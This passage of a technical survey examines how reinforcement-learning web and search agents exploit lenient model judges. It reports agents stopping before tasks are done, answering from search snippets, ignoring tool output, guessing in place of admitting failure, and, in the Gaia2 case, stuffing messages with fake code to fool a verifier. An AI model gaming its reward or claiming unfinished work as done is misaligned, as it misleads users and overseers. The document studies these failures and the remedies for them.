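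For a judge that only passes or rejects, the relationship is simple. Let s be the agent's true success rate, p the share of real successes that the judge passes, and f its false-positive rate on the agent's current runs. The average reward R is then

R = s × p + (1 − s) × f = f + s × (p − f)

The difference p − f is the J of the previous section. As long as p and f stay fixed and J is positive, reward and success rise and fall together. If reward climbs while success drops, the judge's error rates on the agent's runs must have changed. Since p can't exceed 1, the false-positive rate must be at least

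f ≥ (R − s) / (1 − s)

The next table applies this to an invented agent, which a strict evaluator tests on the same 300 tasks at three points in training.

| Round | Average reward | Evaluation tasks completed | Success rate | Lowest possible f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 150 of 300 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 147 of 300 | 49% | 0.29 |
| 80 | 0.70 | 126 of 300 | 42% | 0.48 |

By round 80 the judge must be passing at least 48% of the agent's failures. The judge has not changed since the start, so the agent's failures must have shifted toward kinds that the judge accepts.

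Sampling error limits what can be concluded from the success column. With 300 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or 2.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 5.7 points either way. The loss of three tasks by round 40 is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The eight-point drop by round 80 is borderline. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is 4.1 points, which gives a 95% interval for the drop from almost zero to 16 points.

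Comparing the results task by task is more precise. Suppose the agent completed 42 tasks only at round 0 and 18 only at round 80. The standard error of the difference is then about √(42 + 18) / 300, or 2.6 points, and the true drop probably lies between 3 and 13 points. (Repeating an evaluation on the same tasks gives a smaller spread still. Kar and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.9 points over three repeats on Online-Mind2Web, but such repeats leave out the luck involved in which 300 tasks the benchmark contains.)

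A stalled success rate can be stronger evidence that the judge's pass rates have changed than it first appears. Suppose the judge initially passed 80% of successes and 30% of failures, which gives the starting reward of 0.55. If those rates had held, a reward of 0.64 at round 40 would mean a success rate of 68%. The measured rate is 49%, and sampling error can't account for the 19-point difference.

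This arithmetic assumes that the training tasks and the evaluation tasks are equally hard, which is rarely true. Other results from OpenWebRL show that reward and success can part ways for reasons that have nothing to do with a change of judge:

- Agents that started with and without the 412 demonstrations reached similar training rewards, but their success on Online-Mind2Web differed by about ten points.
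- When Yang and colleagues updated the agent three times on each batch of runs instead of twice, rewards stayed high while success peaked early and then declined.
- The agent's decline under filtered cloning set in even though its rewards were at first competitive with those under GRPO. The early live-web system PAE trains its agent the same way, so it may be open to the same decline.

A gap is therefore a reason to inspect the runs, but it does not establish the cause. The comparison of judges is stronger evidence than the gap alone because Yang and colleagues varied the judge. A developer can remove much of the remaining doubt by having a stricter judge grade the same training runs, so that both scores cover the same tasks and the same agent.

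The absence of a gap doesn't rule out shortcuts either. Kar and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for Weblica, and their agent's success on Online-Mind2Web rose steadily during reinforcement learning. An agent can pick up a shortcut on some tasks and still improve overall if it learns enough on the others.

### Fewer false positives, better agents

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained agents to operate desktop and phone software, and examined false positives more closely than the OpenWebRL team did. They labeled a set of runs by hand and used it to measure several versions of a judge built on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They then trained an agent with each version and tested the agents on tasks in Chrome, the email program Thunderbird and the video player VLC. Scripts checked whether the agents had completed each test task, so the scores did not depend on any judge's leniency.

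| What the judge received | Precision | Real successes passed | Agent's success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's written responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, with repeated votes | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

In Yang, Su and colleagues' main experiments, the judge graded each run four times and passed it only if all four verdicts were favorable. On the same set of labeled runs, adding the agent's responses to the judge's input increased the number of false positives by about 76%, and voting reduced it by about 40%. They attribute the increase to agents that describe a success that never happened.

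They conclude that false positives do more damage than false negatives. They suggest that a pass gives the agent specific behavior to repeat, while a rejection gives less guidance.

The results point that way, but the differences are small. Each step in the table is worth 1.6 points. On the full benchmark of 369 tasks, repeated tests of one agent typically varied by about a point, and the variation on this smaller set would be larger. Training also suffers when a judge rejects most successful work. A version of the judge that received only the final screenshot produced about 16% fewer false positives than the version with all screenshots, but it recognized only 40.4% of the real successes, and the agent trained on it did poorly.

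Nearly 40% of the runs that the voting judge passed were failures, but the agents still improved. The stronger of the two agents raised its score on the full benchmark from 17.7% to 20.2%. A high share of undeserved rewards doesn't necessarily prevent improvement, which fits the earlier finding that judging mistakes do the most harm when the agent can learn to cause them.

Voting makes a judge stricter, but the agent keeps changing and may find failures that even a strict judge accepts. WebRL, a 2024 system for training text-based agents on self-hosted websites, addresses this by training its reward model on the agent's own runs. Hu and colleagues explain that this narrows the mismatch between the judge and the agent's current behavior, which the agent could exploit. They still consider keeping judges reliable over long training an unsolved problem. The new runs also need labels from a trustworthy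 source, because a judge trained on its own verdicts will learn to repeat its mistakes.

Some of the strongest agents are hard for outside researchers to check. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a computer-use agent trained by reinforcement learning over many steps, and reports that the method also worked in other areas such as software engineering. According to Yang and colleagues' overview in OpenWebRL, UI-TARS-2's developers used a mix of judges and released no weights, data or code. Other researchers therefore can't re-grade its training runs with a stricter judge.

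### What the agents learned to do

The OpenWebRL curves would look the same whether the agent had stopped early, trusted snippets or worded its answers more confidently.

Yang and colleagues read 100 failed runs from several OpenWebRL checkpoints. In 51 of them, the agent ran into blocked pages or other trouble with the website. Another 27 failed because of weak reasoning or missing knowledge, including some where the agent met most of a shopper's requirements but overlooked one. In 13, the agent misread the page or clicked the wrong thing, sometimes failing to notice that a filter had not been applied. The last nine involved unclear tasks or wrong verdicts. The overlooked requirements and unnoticed filters resemble shortcut habits, but Yang and colleagues didn't compare agents trained on different judges, so we can't tell from their analysis whether leniency made these failures more common.

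ZeroGUI reports a result that is closer to a habit. Thirty of the benchmark's 369 tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to report failure. The published averages imply that the stronger agent answered about 27 of these correctly before training and about 21 afterward, even though it improved on the feasible tasks. Yang, Su and colleagues suggest that false positives may have made the agent overconfident. If an agent attempts an impossible task and the judge passes the result, training will reinforce the attempt.

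They also suggest that the judge knew too little about the software to recognize an impossible request. The mix of training tasks clearly mattered too. Removing impossible tasks from training lowered the agent's success on such tasks in the three test programs from 41.3% to 22.1%. An agent that practices almost entirely on solvable tasks has little reason to learn when to give up, even if its judge is accurate.

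*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit account. It is a benchmark of assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, messages and a calendar. Its verifier compares every action that changes something on the phone with a reference solution. Details such as which email the agent replied to must match exactly, while a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares free text such as the wording of a message. On 450 hand-labeled runs, the verifier had a precision of 0.99. A judge that used the same language model for the whole decision had a precision of 0.53 and, based on its published figures, passed about a third of the failed runs.

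Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. In these tasks the agent can read without limit, but the verifier checks only its final message to the user, so the reward depended almost entirely on one language model's judgment of that message. The agent began to fill its messages with strings that looked like increasingly complicated code, and the language model passed them.

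In one example, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most events. It wrote in its reasoning that it could now count the events for each contact, but the message it then sent contained no name, only template code with conditions and placeholders for the counting. The agent had apparently gathered the information but skipped the counting.

Froger and colleagues added a second check, the same for every task, in which the language model assesses the style of a message. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. They give one example of the exploit and don't report how often it occurred.

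This agent operated simulated apps, not a browser, so its exploit is indirect evidence about web agents. The exploit is also more like the lone "{" that fooled judges of mathematics answers than like a browsing shortcut. But the same weakness exists on the web. When a web task asks only for information, the agent's final answer is all it produces, and a judge that can't trace the answer back to the pages has little else to evaluate.

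## Why does an agent learn to stop early?

A web agent stops early when it issues `done`, or gives its answer, before the task is complete. In the Lisbon hotel task, a judge can check four requirements: the stay is in Lisbon on the right two nights, the rate is refundable, no refundable hotel is cheaper, and the hotel is on the saved list. The table shows what a judge would receive if the same run ended at each of three points, assuming the judge gets the last three screenshots.

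| The agent issues `done` after | Last three screenshots | Requirements still open |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the cheapest hotel | Filtered results, sorted results, top of the hotel page | Refundable rate, saved list |
| Reading the cancellation terms | Sorted results, top of the hotel page, cancellation terms | Saved list |
| Saving the hotel and opening the list | Cancellation terms, page after the save, saved list | None |

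A judge could easily pass the second run by mistake. Its last page shows a real hotel with free cancellation, and the price matches the agent's answer. A judge that checks only whether the ending looks right would find nothing wrong.

A judge can also miss an unmet requirement if it grades the request as a whole instead of checking each part. In WebGym, Bai and colleagues guard against this by splitting every task into separate facts and rewarding a run only if it satisfies all of them.

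A judge that sees only the last three screenshots has a different problem. If the agent had saved the hotel from the results page, several steps before it read the cancellation terms, those screenshots would look almost the same as in the run that never saved it. In the finished run, they no longer show the results sorted by price, so the judge may doubt the complete run more than the incomplete one.

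An action log helps a judge catch an agent that stopped early, because the log contains no click on the save button. The judge in OpenWebRL receives an action log, but its instructions also let it accept information that the screenshots don't show, as long as that information is consistent with the screenshots and the log. If the agent's answer states that the hotel is on the list, the judge has to notice the missing click to reject the answer.

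### When stopping pays

Suppose the agent has found the hotel and can either stop or go on to save it. Stopping earns the reward with probability f, the judge's false-positive rate on such unfinished runs. Going on earns it with probability c × p, where c is the agent's chance of finishing the task and p is the share of real successes that the judge passes. This counts every run that goes on and fails as a zero, which is how OpenWebRL scores runs that reach the step limit. Going on then pays only if

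c > f / p

Given the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured in-house for the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o, the agent needs at least a 59% chance of finishing (0.45 / 0.76) to break even by continuing. On their outside set, it needs 68%. With the Universal Verifier, the thresholds are 1.5% in-house and 12% on the outside set. The error rates cover all kinds of failed runs, so the break-even point for unfinished hotel bookings could be higher or lower.

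The agent learns to stop early without calculating these odds. If runs that stopped passed more often than runs that went on, training makes the agent stop more often. The last steps of a task can also be the riskiest. Saving a hotel may open a sign-in window that the agent can't get past, and c shrinks as the step limit approaches.

### Step limits, short demonstrations and the loss

Step limits also push agents toward short runs. Bai and colleagues first allowed their agent 15, 30 and 45 steps on easy, medium and hard training tasks. When they cut the limits to 10, 20 and 30, its best success rate on websites it had never trained on rose from 38.2% to 42.9%, with gains at every difficulty. They suggest that a tight limit removes runs that succeed only after much unproductive exploration, so the agent learns more from its early decisions.

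The test set had 1,167 tasks, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gain of nearly five points. But the test used the same kind of judge as training. An agent that had learned to stop early in ways this judge accepts would also have scored higher, although the itemized facts make that less likely.

The shorter limits also left the agent enough steps to finish. Runs that ended in an answer averaged 7.8 steps on easy tasks, 9.9 on medium ones and 11.9 on hard ones. Yang and colleagues tried a tighter limit in OpenWebRL, and it hurt performance. The table gives the success rates of agents trained with different limits, along with the average run length of a much larger model from the same family.

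| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, then 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| 30 throughout | 66.7% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| 15 throughout | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| 10 throughout | 70.6% | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Larger model's average steps | 8.0 | 11.5 | 14.2 |

The 10-step limit did the most damage on the two benchmarks where the larger model averaged more than 10 steps. A limit shorter than the task also makes leniency more harmful. If a task needs 14 steps and the agent gets 10, no run can succeed. A strict judge rejects every run, so the runs on that task have no effect on training. A lenient judge passes some of them, which rewards the agent for stopping before the task is done.

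The way demonstrations are chosen can add to the pressure to stop early. For each task, Yang and colleagues had the larger model make four attempts and kept the shortest one that GPT-4.1 passed. Suppose that one in five passed attempts is unfinished, and that unfinished attempts are always shorter than finished ones. If the judge passed all four, picking one at random would select an unfinished attempt 20% of the time, while picking the shortest would do so 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). These invented figures describe the worst case, since some real unfinished attempts are long. But any rule that prefers short attempts increases the share of demonstrations that are unfinished and wrongly passed.

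The loss function, which turns rewards into updates, can also favor short runs. An earlier form of GRPO for tasks with many turns divides each run's contribution by its number of turns. Suppose one run issues `done` at turn 6, while another clicks save at turn 6 and finishes at turn 12. If both pass and get the same advantage, the early `done` gets a weight of 1/6 and the click on save gets 1/12, so training pushes twice as hard toward stopping. Yang and colleagues removed the division because it weakens learning from harder tasks, which take more steps. Their loss therefore doesn't favor short runs in this way, although their choice of demonstrations does favor them.

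### Is a shorter run a lazier one?

In OpenWebRL, runs became shorter as benchmark success rose, so a short run alone doesn't show that the agent skipped work. The agent can also combine several actions in one step, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter, which saves two steps without skipping any work. In two shopping runs that Yang and colleagues present as examples, the trained agent went back to the results after finding that a product failed one of the user's conditions.

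The count of passages where the agent checks a task's conditions may overstate how careful it was, because the count comes from searching its reasoning for phrases such as "all criteria met". An agent that wrongly believed it had finished would write the same thing. In the dentist example, the agent wrote "This completes the task" at its fourth step, with the website still set to the wrong city.

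Early stopping is easier to study in search agents, because researchers can record which documents a question requires. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that Databricks trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions from document collections. During training, a grader compared its answers with reference answers. On practice questions that the starting model had already solved in all 16 attempts, the average run fell from 51.1 steps to 36.3.

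Much of the saving came from cutting searches the agent no longer needed. The Databricks team examined 87 questions on which the starting model and two later trained versions all found every necessary document. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, the starting model made an average of 134.0 more searches after it had all the evidence, and the final agent made 56.5. Accuracy on these questions rose from 53% to 71%. The trained agent could still search for a long time when a question was hard. On one question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up after 25 steps and the starting model used all 200 steps without answering correctly, while the trained agent found the answer at step 155.

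The agent also learned to answer on partial evidence. On one question with five conditions, the starting model spent its whole budget trying to confirm them all. The trained agent answered after 57 steps in one attempt and after 7 in another, with the last condition unconfirmed. This can be good judgment on a trivia question, where four matching conditions may identify the answer almost for certain. It is riskier in the hotel task, where the missing condition might be that the hotel is on the saved list, because finding the right hotel doesn't make that any likelier.

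Some of the shorter runs clearly ended too early. In one, the agent had retrieved documents containing the numbers for a question about sports statistics and only needed to do some arithmetic. Instead, it kept searching for a ready-made total and stopped after 13 queries without giving an answer. When the team sorted runs by type, they found that the agent gave up early in a larger share of runs as training progressed. They suggest that the agent may have learned a false link between short runs and correct answers.

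A link between short runs and reward could form under any judge. Easy questions take fewer steps and earn more rewards, so short runs are rewarded more often even when nobody rewards shortness itself. The grader had reference answers, so the kind of leniency common in web judges is unlikely to have caused the link. A lenient web judge would strengthen it by also rewarding short runs that failed.

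### Why guessing beats admitting failure

When an agent in OpenWebRL can't save the hotel, an honest report of the failure should earn a reward of zero, because the task isn't done. A false claim of success also earns zero if the judge catches it but earns one if the judge doesn't, so it can never score lower than the honest report.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured how a similar reward affects search agents. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the recipe of Search-R1, an earlier agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward was 1 if the answer exactly matched the stored one and 0 otherwise, and the prompt allowed the model to decline to answer. They then tested it on questions whose supporting passages they had deleted. The untrained model declined to answer 47% of them. Within 100 training steps, that rate fell to between 3% and 14% across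 three training runs.

This is indirect evidence, since the agents used no browser and the reward came from exact matching instead of a model judge. The drop also overstates the loss of good judgment. All the models tested abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so much of the original abstaining had little to do with the evidence.

A second result more closely resembles an agent stopping early on a plausible page. When Yang, Zeng and Li added eight reworded copies of an unsupported claim to the collection, Search-R1's average number of searches fell from 2.49 to about 1.9. The drop was the same whether the claim was true or false. The agent stopped once a passage stated an answer, and usually didn't reach the passage that could have confirmed or refuted it.

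The arithmetic behind guessing is simple. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. An agent whose answer is right with probability s expects to earn

s − (1 − s)λ

from answering, which beats abstaining when s > λ / (1 + λ). If λ is zero, as with exact matching, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, the agent should answer only when it is more than 50% sure.

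With a model judge, an agent's expected reward depends on the chance that the judge passes its answer. Even an agent that is certain to be wrong passes with probability f, so abstaining gives a higher expected reward only if the penalty for a failed answer exceeds f / (1 − f). The penalty must be above 0.82 for a judge that passes 45% of wrong answers, but 0.09 is enough for one that passes 8%. A penalty that works with a strict judge may therefore not discourage guessing with a lenient one.

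Rewarding abstention directly is another option, but it can easily go wrong. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a search agent a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing to answer. An agent trained from scratch soon refused 99.9% of questions, because refusing takes far less skill than searching successfully. They then made the reward larger for harder questions. If an earlier version of the agent answered a question correctly with probability a, the reward for refusing is 1 − a^0.2, or 0.13 for a question it got right half the time and 0.45 for one it got right 5% of the time. The reward also drops when the agent refuses too often overall.

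This method raised precision (here, the share of attempted answers that were right) from 0.559 to 0.662 in an agent that had first learned from demonstrations. The share of all questions answered correctly fell from 0.552 to 0.529. Per thousand questions, the agent gave about 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer correct ones. The method worked here with a model judge, but that judge had the correct answers and did not have to infer success from screenshots.

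The gain may not carry over to other questions. When Yang, Zeng and Li tested the agent that Zhang and colleagues released, using its original prompt, it never abstained on questions whose evidence had been deleted. Their own method uses a penalty of 0.1 for wrong answers, and they found that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation gives each abstention the same advantage whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1. With this division, the agent soon abstained on 61% to 79% of the questions it could have answered.

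An agent that was first trained on examples of careful searching, and then without the division, abstained on 37.6% of the questions whose evidence had been deleted, compared with 1.4% for an agent trained on exact matching. It also abstained on 27.8% of the questions whose evidence was available, so it still distinguished poorly between the two kinds of question. Without the penalty, abstention on questions with deleted evidence fell to 20.6% and precision fell from 47.1% to 42.3%.

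### Searching too much

Outcome rewards can also make an agent search too much instead of stopping early. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a reward for correct answers only. By training step 50, it almost always searched before answering, even when it could have answered correctly without searching. The share of searches it made after finding enough evidence rose to about 50%.

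Both faults arise because the credit a step earns under an outcome reward depends only on its effect on the verdict. Searching makes correct answers more likely and has no penalty, so the agent searches more than it needs to. Saving a hotel also has no penalty, apart from the risk of running out of steps, but the agent gains nothing by doing it if the judge passes the run anyway. The same web agent could therefore waste steps looking for a hotel and then stop without saving it.

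A fixed penalty for each search can teach an agent to skip searches it needs. When Tang and colleagues tried one, the agent's accuracy fell below that of the agent without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. Their alternative estimates whether a question requires search by comparing attempts made with and without it. It penalizes only unnecessary searches, and only in runs that end in a correct answer. The resulting agent averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy across seven benchmarks, compared with 1.25 searches and 42.9% for Search-R1.

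For web agents, the equivalent would be to penalize extra steps only in runs that completed the task. But a lenient judge passes some unfinished runs, and these would count as completed. Because they are shorter, they would receive a smaller penalty, which would give the agent another reason to stop early.

### Measuring what was left undone

The share of requirements for which the run contains visible evidence when the agent stops is a better measure of early stopping than step counts or the judge's pass rate, which can't distinguish it from efficiency. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach with a benchmark of 200 questions on a controlled copy of Wikipedia. It recorded the pages each agent visited and scored whether the agent had the evidence it needed separately from whether it answered correctly or refused when it should have. GPT-5 had enough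 evidence for 79% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly. It scored 8.9 out of 100 for appropriate refusal, and the best of the 25 models scored 54.

Song and colleagues also give credit for facts that a model already knows. A measure for web tasks should not, because no model can know today's hotel prices or the contents of a user's saved list from memory.

To apply the measure, an evaluator lists the requirements before reading the run, then checks every page up to `done` for evidence that settles each one. The three hotel runs in the table at the start of this section score 2 of 4, 3 of 4 and 4 of 4. The dentist run scores 1 of 2 because its pages show the five-star rating but not the distance from the right zip code. Evidence that a requirement can't be met should also count. For example, an agent that runs into a sign-in window and reports that it couldn't save the hotel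 should get credit for the fourth requirement, unlike one that never tried.

A developer can then compare the share of settled requirements with run length across training, using the runs that the judge passed. If the average run drops from 14 steps to 9 and the share holds steady or rises, the agent has become more efficient. If both fall, it is learning to stop early. People should check a sample of the scores, because a model that overlooks a missing save when judging a run may also overlook it when scoring the requirements. The scoring task is at least narrower, since the evaluator has to point to the page that settles each requirement.

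## Why does an agent answer from search-result snippets?

A snippet is the line or two of text that a search engine shows with each result's title and address. The search engine usually takes it from a copy of the page that it stored earlier. In the Lisbon hotel task, the line offering refundable rooms from 58 euros was a snippet.

Snippets can be misleading in several ways. The stored copy may be days old, and the price may have changed since. The search engine shortens the text and may drop a condition that matters, such as "if you cancel 14 days before arrival". Hotel pages also often include a box of similar offers, so 58 euros may be the price of a different hotel. Opening the page would usually settle the question within a step or two.

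### What judges fail to check

The simplest judges compare the agent's final answer with a stored one. The agent in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has one tool that searches Google and returns addresses with snippets, and another that reads a page and extracts what is relevant. In the improved version, a model judge compares the final answer with the reference, and no earlier step is rewarded. The judge is accurate, agreeing with a stronger model 97.62% of the time, but a correct answer earns the same reward whether the agent got it from a snippet or from the page.

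In *HybridResearcher*, Yoon, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a check for correct answers can overlook. They trained an agent on questions that require both a database query and a web search. When they had larger models produce example runs and kept those with correct answers, 79.5% of the accepted runs contained no substantive database query because the models had answered from memory. An agent that imitated those runs would learn to skip the database too.

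Judges of live web tasks check an agent's answer against the screenshots. A search results page can seem to support the answer, for example when both give the same hotel name and a price of 58 euros. Unless the judge's instructions distinguish a results page from the hotel's own page, the judge may accept the snippet as confirmation.

A judge may also not check whether the agent opened the source that the user named. One WebGym task starts at arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, and asks the agent to go to the website of the university that runs it (Cornell) and report the current number of undergraduates. Bai and colleagues show a run in which an agent trained on an earlier, simpler set of tasks never reached Cornell's website, and they attribute this to the simplicity of its training tasks. Their example doesn't show the agent answering from a snippet, but a search for Cornell's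 enrollment would probably bring up a number, perhaps last year's. If a judge's criteria mention only the number, the judge would have no reason to reject that answer. In WebGym, a task's reference answer, where there is one, overrides the judge's itemized criteria.

### Why the reward rarely corrects the habit

Snippets are often right, so it is hard to penalize an agent for relying on them. Suppose an agent's snippet answers are correct 80% of the time. Reading the page would raise this to 90% when the page loads, but one page in twenty fails to load, so overall accuracy would be 85.5%. Even a perfect judge would reward page reading only 5.5 percentage points more often than answering from snippets.

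A lenient judge shrinks that advantage further. With the in-house error rates of the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o, the average reward is 0.698 for snippet answers and 0.715 for page answers. These rates assume that the judge passes 45% of wrong snippet answers, the same share as for failures in general. If it passed 54% of them, the two strategies would earn the same reward, and above 54% training would favor answering from snippets.

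GRPO also drops groups whose runs all get the same verdict, such as when some runs answer correctly from the snippet and the rest answer correctly from the page. Only groups in which the snippet was wrong and the judge rejected the answers based on it teach the agent to open the page.

### Tasks that a search engine can solve

Some benchmark tasks require almost no interaction with a website. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *An Illusion of Progress?* with a deliberately simple agent that wrote a Google query, clicked one of the returned links to look for the answer, and did nothing else on the site. In a hand-checked test, it solved 51% of 100 WebVoyager tasks spread across the benchmark's websites. It solved 22% of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark they built in response, including nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones.

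The 51% overstates how well an agent can do from snippets alone, because this agent opened one page. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Still, an agent trained on tasks like these can earn a lot of reward, much of it deserved, without learning to use a website.

The earlier example of a thorough strategy and a shortcut used an invented success rate for the shortcut. The next table replaces it with the measured rates from these results and keeps the example's pass rates for the two judges. It shows how often thorough runs must succeed to earn more than the simple search agent.

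| Tasks | Search agent succeeds | Thorough runs must exceed, lenient judge | Thorough runs must exceed, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 51% | 77% | 51% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 22% | 63% | 22% |

After imitation training, the OpenWebRL agent's success rates on the two benchmarks were 60.2% and 47.0%, both between the two thresholds. If its thorough runs succeeded about as often, they would receive more reward than the shortcut under the strict judge and less under the lenient one. This is only a rough indication, because one of the judges' pass rates is invented and the success rates come from different experiments.

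Such tasks may be common in training. One of WebGym's largest task sources is a synthetic set of 128,499 tasks on just 13 websites, which PAE's developers modeled on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues didn't try their search agent on that set, so the share of its tasks the agent could solve is unknown.

### Tool calls that change nothing

An agent can also call a tool and ignore what comes back. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. By their definition, the agent earns high reward by making well-formed tool calls and giving correct answers, while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. They blame the usual reward for research agents:

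R = λ × R_format + (1 − λ) × R_answer

R_format checks the syntax of the agent's output, R_answer checks the final answer, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term depends on whether the agent used what it retrieved. Answering from snippets therefore earns full reward without careful reading, as tool-call hacking does. It is not strictly tool-call hacking, because an agent that copies a price from a snippet uses retrieved text.

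One sign of tool-call hacking is that the agent settles on a single tool. Ma and colleagues studied DeepResearcher, an earlier agent that learned to search and browse the live web, and retrained it with an additional tool. At each training step they measured how evenly the agent spread its calls:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

Here K is the number of tools and pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i. H is 1 when calls are spread evenly across the tools and 0 when the agent uses only one. DeepResearcher's H fell as training continued. In runs sampled from the retrained agent on test questions, 94.6% of calls were web searches and 3.2% opened pages, or about one page-reading call for every 30 searches. If the remaining 2.2% went to a third tool, H was about 0.22.

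A fall in H doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because snippets may have been enough to answer many of the training questions, which came from two collections built on Wikipedia. However, the retrained agent was less accurate than the original on five of seven question sets, so it had not learned to benefit from the extra tool.

The other sign is that altering the retrieved text makes no difference. Ma and colleagues kept the structure of a tool's response but replaced its text with the single word "content". DeepResearcher often carried on as if it had read something useful, writing that it had found the information and would check the next point. This is their most direct evidence, but they give only one reasoning step as an example and don't report a rate. It also doesn't show whether the final answer stayed the same.

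Their remedy gives every retrieved item an identifier. From its second step on, the agent must begin by declaring whether the last response was helpful and, if it was, citing the items it used. Training then averages three rewards:

- The citation reward is +1 for each step with a consistent declaration that cites real items, and −1 otherwise.
- The evidence reward tests whether the declaration depends on the text. If the agent called a response helpful, the trainers replace the cited text with something unrelated and measure how far the agent's probability of calling it helpful drops. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6, and no drop earns nothing. If the agent called the response unhelpful, they insert a relevant-looking snippet and reward a rise.
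- The answer reward depends at first mainly on whether the cited items support the answer. As the agent's accuracy improves, the weight shifts toward whether the answer is correct.

Ma and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way. A model judge rated it 4 to 11 points more accurate than the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven question sets. Adding an irrelevant tool also hurt its accuracy less. On one set of biomedical questions, the extra tool cut DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8 and the new agent's from 45.6 to 43.9. The rewards may not explain all of the improvement, because the new agent was first trained to imitate runs by GPT-5. However, imitation alone produced a much weaker agent.

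This remedy would not stop an agent from answering from snippets. A search result counts as a citable item, so an agent can cite the snippet with the 58-euro price and collect all three rewards if the price is right. The method in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. A judge checks whether each search brought new, relevant evidence and whether the agent reasoned correctly, and in successful runs most of the credit goes to the searches that pass both checks. A snippet can pass both checks as easily as a page.

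### Answers that come before the evidence

Some agents skip the search altogether. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, trained models with three and seven billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, rewarding only answers that exactly matched a stored one. They looked for three faults: answering without any search, repeating a query, and sending an invalid one, such as a blank query or a badly formed tool call. At least one fault appeared in 23.36% of the smaller agent's runs. It answered correctly in 19.78% of those runs and 52.04% of the others. The larger agent answered correctly in 17.4% of its runs with faults and 56.9% of the others. The faults may not explain the whole difference, since agents may repeat themselves more on hard questions.

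Wang, Wei and colleagues then split training into two stages. In the first, the agent earned a reward if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the text it retrieved, and in the second, if it answered correctly. The smaller agent's share of faulty runs fell to 6.96%, and its average accuracy rose from 33.6% to 36.3%.

The first stage's reward can be exploited too. After about 50 training steps, the share of correct answers dropped abruptly while the retrieval reward kept rising, so the second stage has to begin before then. The retrieval reward would also give a snippet containing the right price the same credit as the hotel's page. Each search returned three passages and the agents couldn't open pages, so the experiment shows how outcome rewards affect searching, but not how they affect page reading.

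Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, measured how often an agent names the answer before it has found any evidence. They flagged a run if the agent wrote the correct answer before that answer appeared in any retrieved text. To test the flag, three annotators read 200 runs without knowing which were flagged. They found the behavior in 89% of the flagged runs and 3% of the others.

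The flag detects answers from memory but not answers from snippets, because a snippet counts as retrieved text. A second measure, the round in which the correct answer first appears, comes closer to detecting snippet answers. On OpenSeeker, a public set of training questions, a strong agent made an average of 50.2 retrieval calls in its successful runs, but the answer had appeared after an average of only 2.5 rounds. Most of the searching in a long run can therefore happen after the answer has appeared.

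Deng, Chen and colleagues identify four weaknesses in questions that make early answers possible, and give an example of each.

| Weakness in the question | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| One search result covers several clues | Its first query about a company with roots in Apia, Samoa, returned a snippet with the company's name and several of the facts described |
| One clue nearly gives the answer away | It searched for only one of four clues about a year, the first regular color broadcasts in the US, and found 1951 |
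| The question contains searchable wording | It searched for a union leader's remark about wanting "to work, not protest" and found the name |
| The model already knows the answer | It named Cleopatra before its first search |

They then built questions without these weaknesses. They started from obscure subjects, often ones without an English Wikipedia page, and took facts from different kinds of sources. They combined facts so that no single page was likely to state the result, such as that two artists performed at the same venue. They also hid names and blurred exact values, so that 1863 became "the second half of the nineteenth century". Finally, they had a strong agent attempt each draft and revised any it solved in fewer than 30 retrieval calls.

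An ablation removed six of these precautions one after another. With all six gone, the agent solved 92.0% of the questions instead of 64.2%, and its successful runs took 30.7 retrieval calls instead of 92.3. It also named the answer before finding it in 26.1% of successful runs instead of 12.7%. Some public question sets have a lower rate of such early answers, so the main strength of the new questions is that they delay the answer.

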